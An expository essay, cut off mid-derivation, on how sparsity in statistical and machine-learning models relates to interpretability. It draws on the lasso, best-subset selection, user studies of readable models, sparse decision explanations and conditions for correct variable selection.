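# Sparsity as a route to interpretable models, and why the right sparsity pattern depends on the data

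## Sparse models and what it means to interpret one

A sparse model is a statistical or machine-learning model in which most parameters are zero. A parameter is a number that a fitting procedure sets from data, such as a coefficient in a regression equation or the weight on a connection in a neural network. In a dense model, most parameters are nonzero. Gregorová (2018), in *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities*, writes that sparse models resist overfitting (fitting chance patterns in one sample), need less computation, reduce the cost of collecting and storing data, and are easier to interpret. Interpretability is the least straightforward of these benefits because it depends on the data and the reader as well as the number of zeros.

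### Eight variables, three coefficients

*Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) includes an example small enough to read in full. It uses data from men who were about to have their prostates removed to predict the logarithm of their level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that tends to rise with prostate disease. The predictors are eight clinical measures: cancer volume, prostate weight, age, the amount of benign enlargement, invasion of the seminal vesicles, penetration of the prostate's capsule, and two measures based on the Gleason score, a grade that pathologists give to the tumour. Several are log-transformed, and all eight are rescaled to the same spread so that their coefficients are comparable.

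A linear model multiplies each variable by a coefficient and adds up the results. Ordinary least squares, which picks the coefficients with the smallest total squared error, gives all eight variables a nonzero coefficient, from 0.69 for cancer volume down to 0.03 for the Gleason score. Tibshirani's lasso, a method that limits the summed absolute size of the coefficients, leaves three:

log PSA = 2.48 + 0.56 × (log cancer volume) + 0.16 × (seminal vesicle invasion) + 0.10 × (log prostate weight)

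If two men match on vesicle invasion and prostate weight but one has a log cancer volume one standard deviation higher, the model predicts that his log PSA will be 0.56 higher, which is a PSA about 75% higher. Vesicle invasion and a heavier prostate also go with higher predicted PSA, though more weakly. Age and the other four measures don't affect this model's prediction, but that doesn't mean PSA is unrelated to age. Least squares gave age a coefficient of −0.15 on the same data.

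The model's sparsity level is three, the number of nonzero coefficients (often written as L0). Its sparsity pattern is the set of variables with those coefficients. The level does not determine the pattern. With three nonzero coefficients, eight variables allow 56 different patterns, and a thousand variables allow more than 166 million.

A simulation in the same paper shows that a sparse model can have about the right number of variables without having the right ones. Tibshirani generated data sets of 20 observations each from a model whose true coefficients were 3, 1.5, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 and 0. He ran best-subset selection, which finds the best-fitting set of variables at each size and uses held-out data to choose among the sizes. On average it set 4.8 coefficients to zero, close to the true count of five, but it picked exactly the right three variables only 24% of the time. In another 20% of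 runs it kept the first and fifth variables and dropped the second. The wrong models were also short equations, and nothing in them would have shown a reader that they were wrong.

### Sparse in what?

Which parameters of a model are zero depends on the choice of basis, the set of variables or directions used to write down the data or the model. For example, the model y = 2x₁ has a coefficient of zero on x₂. If we describe the same data by the sum s = x₁ + x₂ and the difference d = x₁ − x₂, the model becomes y = s + d. It makes the same predictions, but neither coefficient is zero.

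Sparse models can also differ in which quantities are zero. In a linear model, a zero coefficient removes an input variable, so sparse inputs and sparse parameters amount to the same thing. In a neural network, they are different. The network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. The weights determine how strongly one unit affects another, and the activations are the values the units take on a particular input. A network could ignore most of its input variables and still have dense connections among the rest. It could also have few connections in total, or many connections but only a few active units at a time.

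For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models with sparse weights and sparse activations. In the sparsest model, about 1 weight in 1,000 and 1 activation in 4 were nonzero. They also warn against confusing their models with mixture-of-experts networks, which run only some of their blocks on each input. Those networks have almost no zero weights, so they are dense in the sense used here.

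"Sparse activity" can mean that few features are active on each input or that each feature is active on few inputs, a distinction drawn in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). A feature here is a direction in a network's internal activity that researchers treat as a candidate unit of meaning. A description that lists only two features for every input looks sparse, but if one of them is always the same, that feature doesn't help distinguish the inputs. Counts also don't transfer between kinds of model. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) raises the question of how to compare a model sparse in features with one sparse in prototypes, which are representative examples used as reference points for new cases. It is not obvious that five features and five prototypes are equally hard for a reader to understand.

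### Accuracy, relevancy and stability

The definitions of interpretability that best fit this subject come from Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning*. They define interpreting a model as extracting relevant knowledge from it about relationships that are in the data or that the model has learned. Errors can enter this process at two points.

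Predictive accuracy is how well a model captures the relationships in the data, usually measured by its error on data held back from fitting. The held-back data have to resemble the population of interest, because results on patients from one hospital may not carry over to another. A low average error can also hide large errors for one group.

The other point is between the model and the person reading it. Descriptive accuracy is the degree to which an interpretation captures what the model has learned. It is about as high as it can be for the three-term PSA equation, because the equation is the whole model. A large neural network may predict far better on a complicated problem, but any summary of it short enough to read will leave things out. Practitioners therefore sometimes have to choose between a simple model that they can describe exactly and a complex one that fits better but that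 they can describe only roughly.

Even when both kinds of accuracy are high, an interpretation may not be useful. Murdoch and colleagues call an interpretation relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem. A doctor diagnosing one patient and an engineer checking an image classifier for racial discrimination need different information from a model. *Two-step pragmatic subgroup discovery for heterogeneous treatment effects analyses* applies their framework to the search for groups of patients who respond differently to a treatment.

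Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Interpretable machine learning*, the preprint of the same paper, that predictive accuracy is the only one of the three qualities that is easy to measure. Researchers often resort to showing a few hand-picked interpretations that look reasonable, which proves little. A better but still partial check is to generate data from a known process and see whether the interpretation recovers it. Tibshirani tested variable selection this way, using data generated from eight known coefficients.

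The associations in an interpretable model are not necessarily causal. Murdoch and colleagues describe a model of pneumonia deaths, fitted to 14,199 patients, in which asthma was associated with a *lower* risk of dying. This association was real in the data because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients aggressively, and the treatment had worked. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have wrongly given these patients low priority. The researchers caught the problem because they could read the part of the model that dealt with asthma by itself.

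Murdoch and colleagues want evidence that a model is stable before anyone interprets its coefficients. If small, reasonable changes to the data or the model shift the predictions or the signs or sizes of the coefficients, nobody should interpret the coefficients. The PSA equation is only partly stable. Tibshirani refitted it to 200 resampled versions of the data and recorded the range covering the middle 90% of values for each coefficient. Only the ranges for cancer volume and vesicle invasion excluded zero, so the 0.10 for prostate weight is better treated as tentative.

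A more specific worry about sparse models is that the sparsity pattern itself may be unstable. In *A Stable Lasso*, Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025) define the stability of a selection method as its capacity to pick the same variables from different samples of the same population. Correlated variables reduce stability because the method can select either of two near-duplicates, and more data may not help. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) describes a case, analysed mathematically by Faletto and Bien, in which two equally relevant variables are highly correlated and a third matters less. When the lasso is run on many random subsamples, the share of runs that select each of the two important variables approaches 50% as the data set grows, while the share that select the minor one approaches 100%. Ranking the variables by selection frequency would therefore put the least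 important one first.

How much instability matters depends on what the model is for. Murdoch and colleagues give the example of a list of seven if-then rules for predicting stroke within a year in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Retraining can change the rules considerably. A caregiver who wants to see how a prediction was made can tolerate this, but it is a much bigger problem for a researcher who hopes to learn what raises the risk of stroke. *Bad estimation, good prediction* (2025) makes the same distinction for sparse models of genetic and molecular data, whose selected variables can be "unstable as a prediction rule, but stable as a prediction".

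### The claim for sparsity, with its conditions

Murdoch and colleagues' case for sparsity is more guarded than the common claim that simple models are interpretable. A practitioner who thinks that a small number of signals drives the outcome has grounds to limit the number of nonzero parameters. If the practitioner builds in the sparsity correctly, it can improve descriptive accuracy, predictive accuracy and relevancy together. Doing so is often difficult, because it requires understanding "the data-specific structure of the sparsity" and how to model it.

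Sparsity improves descriptive accuracy because a reader with fewer parameters to analyse is more likely to understand all of them and how they act jointly. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) connects this to the psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. But setting the wrong parameters to zero also shortens the equation, so a reader can understand a badly chosen sparse model perfectly and still be misinformed about the data.

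Whether sparsity helps or hurts prediction depends on whether the underlying relationship is sparse. When least squares fits a model to n observations with noise of variance σ², each coefficient adds σ²/n to the expected squared error of the fitted values, even if its variable is unrelated to the outcome. Someone who knew beforehand that five of eight coefficients were zero could leave them out and remove five-eighths of that error without losing any signal. If some of those coefficients were not zero, leaving them out would discard signal. Tibshirani's simulations show both outcomes. When only one of the eight variables mattered, best-subset selection had a median error of 0.64, against 2.89 for least squares with all eight. When all eight mattered equally, selection did worse than the full model, with a median error of 9.05 against 6.50.

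Murdoch and colleagues illustrate relevancy with genomics, where a data set may have thousands or even millions of features and the useful product is a short list of candidates for the next experiment. They cite a study of gene expression in fruit flies and roundworms that used sparsity penalties to reduce the interactions among features to heatmaps small enough for a person to analyse. The researchers also checked that the results held up under different starting points and settings, as stability requires.

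A short list is useful only if its readers can do something with it. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning*, argue that researchers who search for equations in data tend to conflate sparsity with interpretability. In all 16 works they compare, a compact formula is at least part of what makes a result interpretable, and only two also require it to have a physical meaning. Their counterexample is the equation u = λ₁F − λ₂F², with both λs positive. If F is the force on the end of a beam and u is the distance that the end moves, an engineer will recognise an elastic response in the first term and a stiffening effect in the second, and will distrust the prediction that beyond F = λ₁/2λ₂ pushing harder bends the beam less. If F is instead hours of study and u is a test score, the formula is just as sparse, but it is no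 longer clear what the two terms stand for or where the formula stops making sense.

This is a good objection to defining interpretability as sparsity. It is weaker against Murdoch and colleagues, who tie relevancy to an audience and a problem and say only that sparsity *can* improve it. But it does add to what a practitioner has to know, because the engineer interpreted the equation using mechanics learned before seeing it. Gregorová's thesis addresses the common situation in which such knowledge is insufficient, where the data have some sparse pattern worth exploiting but nobody understands the problem well enough to build that pattern into the model in advance. The case for sparsity then depends on what a reader gains from the zeros and on how anyone can know where they belong.

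## How fewer parameters help a reader, and where the help ends

Setting parameters to zero most obviously helps a reader by leaving fewer quantities to keep in mind. The working-memory limit of about seven items is only a loose guide to how many are too many, because items vary in size. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of CIAFBINSA, which is nine letters but only three items for anyone who knows the American agencies CIA, FBI and NSA. Similarly, a doctor can probably keep three coefficients in mind more easily when they apply to measurements she uses every day than when they apply to measurements she has never seen.

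Zeros also make it easier to give each remaining parameter a meaning. Murdoch and colleagues write that once the nonzero parameters are few and stable, a practitioner can treat their variables as meaningfully related to the outcome and interpret the size and direction of each coefficient. This is harder in a longer model because its variables overlap. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, fitted an eight-feature linear model to apartment prices in New York, and it gave the total number of rooms a negative coefficient. The model also counted bedrooms, so the negative coefficient corrected for the overlap and doesn't mean that buyers dislike rooms. Their two-feature model, which used only bathrooms and floor area, had no coefficient with a puzzling sign.

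A model made of short parts can still be hard to read. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) examines three methods that build a model by adding up many short if-then rules. A single rule is easy to read, but several may apply to the same case, and rules that use the same variables sometimes push the prediction in opposite directions. To trace one prediction, a reviewer has to find and add up every rule that applies.

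### Working out a prediction by hand

Murdoch and colleagues call a model simulatable if its intended reader can work through the whole of its decision process for any input. The two-feature apartment model qualifies:

price = $350,000 × (bathrooms) + $1,000 × (square feet) − $260,000

For a one-bathroom apartment of 925 square feet, this gives $1,015,000.

A caregiver can use Murdoch and colleagues' stroke-risk list without doing any arithmetic, by starting at the top and stopping at the first line that fits the patient. Its makers used data on 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, covering their age, gender, earlier drugs and conditions, and whether they had a stroke within a year of diagnosis. The list's accuracy is competitive with that of other methods.

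| Line | Condition | Risk of stroke within a year (uncertainty range) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body) and age over 60 | 58.9% (53.8–63.8%) |
| 2 | Otherwise, cerebrovascular disorder | 47.8% (44.8–50.7%) |
| 3 | Otherwise, transient ischaemic attack (a brief loss of blood flow to the brain) | 23.8% (19.5–28.4%) |
| 4 | Otherwise, blocked or narrowed carotid artery without infarction | 15.8% (12.2–19.6%) |
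| 5 | Otherwise, altered state of consciousness and age over 60 | 16.0% (12.2–20.2%) |
| 6 | Otherwise, age 70 or under | 4.6% (3.9–5.4%) |
| 7 | Otherwise | 8.7% (7.9–9.6%) |

For a 75-year-old whose only listed condition is a transient ischaemic attack, the first two lines don't apply and the third does, so the estimate is 23.8%. The caregiver can tell the patient that the attack produced that number, and that the estimate would be 8.7% without it. She can also see that age doesn't affect the estimate on this line, so a 45-year-old with the same history would also get 23.8%. If that seems wrong to her, she can overrule the list.

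Readers have to go through the lines in order. The 8.7% at the bottom is the estimate for patients over 70 who match none of the lines above, not the risk for everyone over 70. The list is very easy to simulate, but its lines don't have the independent meanings that the coefficients of a short linear model can have.

### A list short enough to test

Hand-calculated predictions are usually of no use to a biologist looking for interactions between genes, who has too many possibilities to try. A thousand genes form 499,500 pairs, and many genomic features are active only in certain cells or stages of development.

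Murdoch and colleagues describe a study of fruit flies and roundworms that used sparse canonical correlation analysis to narrow the search. Canonical correlation analysis takes two sets of variables and computes a weighted sum of each, with weights chosen to make the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. The ordinary version gives practically every variable some weight. The sparse version adds a penalty that sets most weights to zero, leaving a small group of variables whose values rise and fall together. Statisticians and biologists could then discuss heatmaps of these groups and decide what to test.

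Omissions from such a list are harder to discover than false inclusions. Testing a pair of genes that don't interact wastes an experiment but exposes the error, whereas nobody may ever test an interacting pair that the list leaves out. A reader can't detect the omission from the list alone. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) describes a user study with the same difficulty. The study's questionnaire normally asks whether an explanation includes only the most relevant variables, but the researchers removed that question because participants saw five selected features and never the full set they came from.

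### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used their apartment models to test whether simplicity helps people in practice. They ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total and registered their hypotheses in advance.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants from the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. All of them saw the same eight facts about each apartment. Four groups had a model that used either two of the facts or all eight, and they could see either its coefficients or only its prediction. A fifth group had no model. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models' rounded predictions were nearly always identical, so that differences in behaviour would come from how they presented the model. For each of twelve test apartments, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction,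 and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were clearly the best at guessing their model's predictions. But they didn't follow those predictions any more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its coefficients hidden. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average by copying the model.

The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a mistake by the model. The researchers invented one of them, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives it a price of about $1.5 million, of which more than $1 million is for the bathrooms. People who could see "$350,000 per bathroom" on the screen corrected the model less than people who couldn't see the coefficients. The other apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The two groups moved away from the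 model's prediction for it by similar amounts, but those who saw the coefficients made worse estimates of the price.

A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth to match typical American ones, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw any model, and the disadvantage of visible coefficients disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the display of numbers had been distracting people from the odd apartments. They tested this in a fourth experiment with 800 people, half of whom saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less when there was no warning, but there was no significant difference when there was one. Anchoring is another possible cause, since participants in the first two experiments had just written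 down their own guess at the model's inflated price. But it can't fully explain the gap, which remained when the fourth experiment dropped that step.

Among the four ways of presenting the model, showing all eight coefficients led to the worst guesses of its predictions and the worst price estimates in the first two experiments, although this comparison was not among the registered hypotheses. If people are going to see a model's coefficients, two seem better than eight. But the number of features had no strong effect on whether people caught the model's mistakes.

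The researchers came up with the odd apartments by looking at their own model. They saw its large coefficient on bathrooms and realised that it would overvalue a small apartment with several of them. The readable model therefore helped experts who were looking for failures in advance, but it didn't help lay people spot its mistakes while pricing one apartment after another. The experiments covered only lay people and one linear model, so doctors or loan officers might behave differently. Participants with the two-feature version could also see six facts that it ignored, which may have made them trust it less.

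### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Counting features or rules treats every addition as equal, but Lage and colleagues found that different additions affect readers differently. They wrote sets of if-then rules by hand, in the style of machine-generated ones, and told participants that the rules described the food preferences or medical treatment of aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked one, or said whether it would still be right if one fact changed. The researchers recruited 150 people for each of six experiments and analysed data from the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take too long to answer.

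Each newly defined concept added about six seconds to the time readers took to answer correctly. An extra line added about one second, and an extra term in a rule's output added about two. Repeating the same condition in more lines made no significant difference. By these estimates, going from two lines to ten adds about as much time as introducing one or two new concepts.

People also took 8 to 13 seconds longer to answer when the rules defined a recurring condition once and then referred to it by name than when the rules spelled it out each time. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that the definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, so the extra difficulty probably made them slower rather than less accurate.

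The form of an explanation matters too, even when the number of variables stays the same. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) ran 27,600 trials with 340 people, who tried to predict how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms from six attributes. Some participants saw a list of weights, some saw rules in a decision tree, and some saw both. Weights helped most with the wines, whose attributes had a roughly linear relationship to the answer, and rules helped most with the mushrooms, where the relationship was less linear. People also found rules harder to apply from memory than from the page. The different results for wines and mushrooms are some evidence that the best format depends on the data, as the best sparsity pattern does.

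In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) started with a loan-default equation that multiplies 42 features, each raised to its own power. Hardly anyone could read the equation, even though nothing in it is hidden. They cut it down to a rule about whether each of seven features is high or low. Across four financial data sets, dropping the weaker features barely reduced predictive performance. Finance professionals and AI researchers found the simplified forms easier to read, though the two groups preferred different forms.

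But some simplified rules no longer ranked applicants as the original equation did, even though they still predicted well. A small example from the same paper shows how this can happen, using three warning signs for credit-card default: heavy use of the credit limit, a short time in work, and youth. A scorecard gives them 5, 3 and 1 points and flags anyone with at least 6. A simpler tally counts the signs and flags anyone with at least two. Both rules are easy to follow and use the same three variables, but they disagree about a young applicant who has just started work and uses little credit. She has two signs but only four points, so only the tally flags her.

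It remains uncertain how many items are too many. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites a human study by Ramaswamy and colleagues on explanations of image classifiers in terms of concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing. Participants were most accurate with at most 8 concepts, the largest group preferred fewer than 16, and the researchers recommended a maximum of 32. Longer lists can also add very few correct concepts. In an example from *Clarity* (2026), one method picked 20 concepts for an image, 10 of them correct, and another picked 54, of which 11 were correct.

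In a test in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), longer explanations were more useful than the shortest sufficient one. The test measured how much an auditor looking for dangerous behaviour in a model gains from seeing features of the model's internal activity. In theory, three features were enough for the full benefit, but the measured benefit kept rising as the number of features increased. For tabular data, *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) still lists the effect of explanation size on people's accuracy and speed as something for researchers to measure.

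### Explaining one decision

Someone whom a bank has turned down for a loan wants to know what counted against her, and may not care how many variables the bank's model has. In *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) distinguish decision sparsity, which concerns a single decision, from global sparsity, which is a property of the whole model. Their measure, the Sparse Explanation Value (SEV), compares the applicant with a reference, meaning a typical person who gets the opposite decision.

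In their example, the applicant rents her home, wants to borrow more than $10,000 and has only a high-school education. The model rates her a high risk. The reference person has a mortgage, a loan of $5,000 to $10,000 and a bachelor's degree, and the model rates this person a low risk. Taking each of the three features from one person or the other gives 2³ = 8 combinations. The model's ratings of all eight follow a simple rule: the risk is high if the loan is over $10,000, or if the applicant both rents and has only a high-school education.

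There are two ways to count from here:

- SEV⁻ is the smallest number of the applicant's features that must change to the reference's values before the decision flips. A smaller loan isn't enough, because she still rents and has no degree. Changing only her housing or her education isn't enough either, because the loan is still large. A smaller loan together with either of the other changes makes her a low risk, so SEV⁻ = 2.
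- SEV⁺ starts from the reference and counts how many of the applicant's features it takes to turn a low risk into a high one. The large loan does this alone, so SEV⁺ = 1.

The two numbers measure different things. "Your loan is too large" is enough to justify the refusal, but an applicant who then asked for a smaller loan would be refused again.

Sun and colleagues found that models with many parameters often have low SEVs. On a German credit data set, they trained three kinds of dense model that used up to all 20 features. On average, a high-risk rating took between 1.0 and 1.1 features to justify and between 1.6 and 1.7 to reverse. On a data set about income, a lasso-type model with 88% of its coefficients at zero had an average SEV⁺ of 1.95. A model that they trained specifically for short explanations had no zero coefficients, and its average was 1.00, the lowest possible, with a negligible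 loss of performance. So a model doesn't have to be sparse for its individual decisions to have short and exact explanations. Explanations aren't always this short, though. On a data set about home-equity loans, reversing a decision took about four changes on average.

The answer also depends on the choice of reference. Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024), in *Improving Decision Sparsity*, describe a 21-year-old with three years of credit history who learns that 15 years would have got him the loan. This explanation is short and true to the model, but he would have had to start borrowing at age six. They propose several references, one for each cluster of people who received the favourable decision, so that each applicant is compared with someone more similar. They also suggest changing further features until the result resembles a real person, which can make the explanation longer.

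Some features, such as age, can't be changed. When Sun and colleagues barred age and gender from the explanations of a model that predicts reoffending, 34% of the high-risk predictions had no explanation left, because no change to the other features would reverse them. Retraining the model cut this to about 3%, while its accuracy fell from 68% to 65%. The researchers acknowledge that if a model is biased by age or gender, explanations that leave out those features can hide the bias. A regulator looking for that bias needs to examine the whole model, and a thousand one-line explanations of separate decisions may be a poor substitute.

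### Short equations that nobody can derive

Everything so far concerns whether people can use a model or follow its decisions. Rowan and Doostan argue that scientists want something more, and that sparsity doesn't provide it. They call a learned model in the physical sciences interpretable, whatever the length of its equation, if someone can derive it from basic physical principles or if it is an empirical component of a model derived that way.

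They imagine an algorithm that looks for an equation for the concentration c of a substance along a line, and finds this:

∂c/∂t + λ₁ ∂c/∂x − λ₂ ∂²c/∂x² − λ₃c + λ₄ |∂c/∂x| c = 0

The first term is the change in concentration over time. A physicist will recognise the next three as the substance being carried by a flow, spreading by diffusion, and reacting. The last term is as short as the others, but it matches no familiar mechanism. Even if the equation predicts new data perfectly, the physicist doesn't know why that term is there. She could dismiss it as unphysical, but if she accepts only terms she already recognises, she can't discover anything new.

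Their historical example is Kepler, whose third law says that the square of a planet's orbital period T is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun (strictly, the semi-major axis of its orbit). A planet four times as far away takes eight times as long to go round. The law is about as sparse as a law can be, and Kepler had no idea why it held. Newton supplied the reason some 70 years later. For a circular orbit of radius r, the derivation takes one step. Setting the sun's gravitational pull, GMm/r², equal to the force that keeps a planet of mass m on its circle, 4π²mr/T², gives

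T² = (4π²/GM) r³

This is Kepler's third law with its constant explained. The planet's mass cancels out and the sun's mass M remains, so the same formula describes the orbits of Jupiter's moons when M is Jupiter's mass.

The objection is right that a short equation doesn't prove scientific understanding. But Rowan and Doostan's definition of interpretability excludes basic principles, since there is nothing deeper to derive them from, and they accept that this rules out the most revolutionary discoveries. Yet the definition would include a formula for the energy stored in a deformed material even if the formula were a dense neural network, because physicists know what the quantity is and where it belongs in the theory. An engineer could know all this and still be unable to tell from the network how the energy changes as the material stretches, which is something a sparse formula can help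 show.

Rowan and Doostan also grant that sparsity is useful before anyone understands an equation, because it "leaves the door open for future interpretation". Derivations in physics often end in short equations and rarely in anything like a deep neural network, so a short equation is more likely to follow from known principles. Kepler's laws were compact enough for Newton to derive, and the derivation helped confirm his theory. Rowan and Doostan doubt that this benefit extends to purely empirical relations, which nobody expects to derive. The stroke list is presumably one of these, and its value depends on whether caregivers can apply it correctly and notice when it is wrong.

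## How a fitting procedure chooses the zeros, and when it chooses correctly

Anyone who interprets a sparse model relies on the procedure that chose its zeros, and two reasonable procedures can choose different zeros from the same data. Best-subset selection and the lasso, for example, both minimise a model's error plus a penalty for complexity, but the penalty is proportional to the number of nonzero coefficients in best-subset selection and to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values in the lasso.

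### A charge per variable or a charge for size

With p predictors, best-subset selection finds the coefficients β₁, …, βₚ that minimise

average squared error + c × (number of nonzero coefficients)

The lasso charges for the total absolute size of the coefficients:

average squared error + λ × (|β₁| + … + |βₚ|)

The analyst sets the penalty, c or λ, and a larger penalty generally produces more zeros. Tibshirani capped the summed absolute size of the coefficients instead of penalizing it, which leads to the same solutions.

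The difference is easiest to see with uncorrelated predictors, each scaled to have mean zero and variance one. The best value of each coefficient then doesn't depend on the others, and moving a coefficient from its least-squares value b to β adds (β − b)² to the average squared error. Suppose least squares gives four predictors the coefficients 3.0, 1.2, 0.8 and −0.3, with c = 1 and λ = 2.

Best-subset selection compares b², the error added by dropping a variable, with the penalty of 1 for keeping it. Dropping the third variable would add 0.64, so the procedure drops it. Dropping the second would add 1.44, so the procedure keeps it and leaves its coefficient unchanged. Coefficients above the threshold of 1 in absolute value therefore stay as they are, and the rest become zero.

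In the lasso, raising the third coefficient from zero to a tiny positive number ε lowers the error by about 1.6ε but adds 2ε to the penalty, so the coefficient stays at exactly zero. For the first variable, the error initially falls by 6 per unit of coefficient. This rate shrinks as the coefficient approaches 3.0. The lasso stops at 2.0, where the rate equals the penalty of 2 per unit. In general, the lasso moves every coefficient towards zero by λ/2, which is 1 here, and sets it to zero if it would otherwise change sign.

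| Least squares | Best subset | Lasso | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| −0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.15 |

The last column shows ridge regression, which penalizes the squares of the coefficients (here with a penalty weight of 1). A tiny coefficient ε adds only ε² to the penalty, much less than the 1.6ε it takes off the error, so ridge regression shrinks coefficients without setting any of them to zero.

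Here the lasso and best-subset selection keep the same two variables, but the lasso also shrinks their coefficients. It did the same in the PSA model, where the coefficient for cancer volume fell from 0.69 to 0.56. Shrinkage does little harm to selection when predictors are uncorrelated, but it can make the lasso select the wrong variables when they are correlated.

When predictors are correlated, the lasso's coefficients can't be calculated separately, but the same balance holds. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, write it as two conditions. For each variable in the model, the rate at which the error would fall if its coefficient moved farther from zero must equal λ. For each variable outside the model, this rate can't exceed λ.

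The lasso also takes little computation. Its objective is convex, so a search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. An algorithm called LARS can trace the solutions for every value of λ with about as much computation as one ordinary regression. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) lists its steps. LARS starts with all coefficients at zero and finds the variable most correlated with the residual, the part of the outcome that the model hasn't yet explained. It moves that variable's coefficient until a second variable is equally correlated with the residual, then moves both coefficients together until a third variable is equally correlated, and so on. If a coefficient returns to zero, its variable leaves the model. In the example with four predictors, the variables enter when the threshold falls to 3.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.3.

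### Searching for the best subset

Best-subset selection has no such shortcut when predictors are correlated. The obvious method is to fit every subset, which means 256 models for eight variables and more than a trillion for forty.

A cleverer algorithm probably can't remove this difficulty in general. In *Variable Selection is Hard*, Foster, Karloff and Thaler (2014) cite Natarajan's proof that finding the sparsest model within a given error is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for this problem would give us fast algorithms for a huge class of problems for which nobody has found one. They extend the result to algorithms that may use more variables than necessary and leave some error. In their version, the data are a table of zeros and ones, the outcome is 1 in every row, and some unknown set of k columns reproduces the outcome exactly. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast algorithm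 can always find even an approximate solution with moderately more than k columns.

The simplest of these proofs turns set cover, a known hard problem, into a regression whose target is 1 in every row. Each column stands for a set and each row for an element, with a 1 where the set contains the element. If k sets cover every element without overlapping, their columns add up to 1 in every row, so k variables fit the target exactly. If no small collection of sets covers everything, any small selection of columns has a row where all of them are zero, and the model predicts 0 there instead of 1. Stacking many copies of the table makes that error large. A fast algorithm for approximate sparse regression could therefore also determine whether a small cover exists.

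This is a worst-case result, and many real data sets are easier. But *Lower bounds on the performance of polynomial-time algorithms for sparse linear regression* (Zhang, Wainwright and Jordan, 2014) shows that the difficulty can also affect prediction. When some predictors are nearly combinations of others, fast algorithms that must return a sparse model can predict substantially worse than the best possible method.

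Greedy search reduces the computation by making one choice at a time. Forward stepwise selection adds the variable that most reduces the error, refits the model, and repeats. Backward elimination starts with all the variables and removes the least useful one at each step. Choosing ten variables out of forty by forward selection takes only 355 fits. However, basic forward selection never removes a variable it has added, so it can't correct an early mistake.

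An analyst also has to decide how large a penalty to put on each variable. With n observations and noise of variance σ², adding a useless variable reduces the mean squared error on the data used for fitting by σ²/n on average, so the penalty needs to be larger than that. When σ² is known, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) sets the penalty at 2σ²/n, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) sets it at σ² ln(n)/n. With uncorrelated predictors and normally distributed noise, AIC keeps any given useless variable about 16% of the time, however large the sample. BIC keeps it about 0.9% of the time with 1,000 observations, and the rate falls towards zero as the sample grows. AIC's lower penalty makes it less likely to miss weak but real effects, which can matter more than excluding every useless variable if the aim is prediction. Zhao and Yu point out that applying BIC to all subsets will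 find the true model given enough data, but the computation is infeasible for even a moderate number of variables.

Exact search is feasible for some small models, even with an enormous number of candidates. A scoring system that gives each of ten features a whole number of points from −5 to 5 has about 26 billion possible versions. Exact methods use branch and bound, which rules out whole groups of candidates at once. Suppose a search for if-then lists minimizes the error rate plus one percentage point for each rule, and the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 20% of cases, for a total of 23. If the first four rules of another list already misclassify 20% of all cases, its total will be at least 24 whatever rules follow, so the search can discard every list that begins with those four rules. The same idea works for small decision trees and, with different bounds, for scoring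 systems.

When such a search finishes, it proves that no other model of that kind has a better total on the same data. This is useful to a hospital that wants the most accurate seven-line list it can get. The search doesn't prove that the list uses the variables that drive the outcome, or that another sample would produce the same list.

### When the lasso selects the true variables

Suppose a linear model with a few nonzero coefficients generated the data. Zhao and Yu asked when the lasso will select exactly the variables with nonzero coefficients, and give those coefficients the correct signs, with probability approaching 1 as the sample grows. The answer depends mainly on what they call the irrepresentable condition.

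To check it, take a variable that doesn't belong in the true model and regress it on those that do. Multiply each of the resulting coefficients by +1 or −1, according to the sign of that variable's coefficient in the true model, and add them up. The total must lie strictly between −1 and 1, and this must be true of every irrelevant variable. In symbols:

|C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁)| < 1

C₁₁ contains the correlations among the relevant variables, and C₂₁ contains those between the irrelevant and relevant variables. The product C₂₁C₁₁⁻¹ gives the regression coefficients just described, and sign(β₁) is the list of +1s and −1s.

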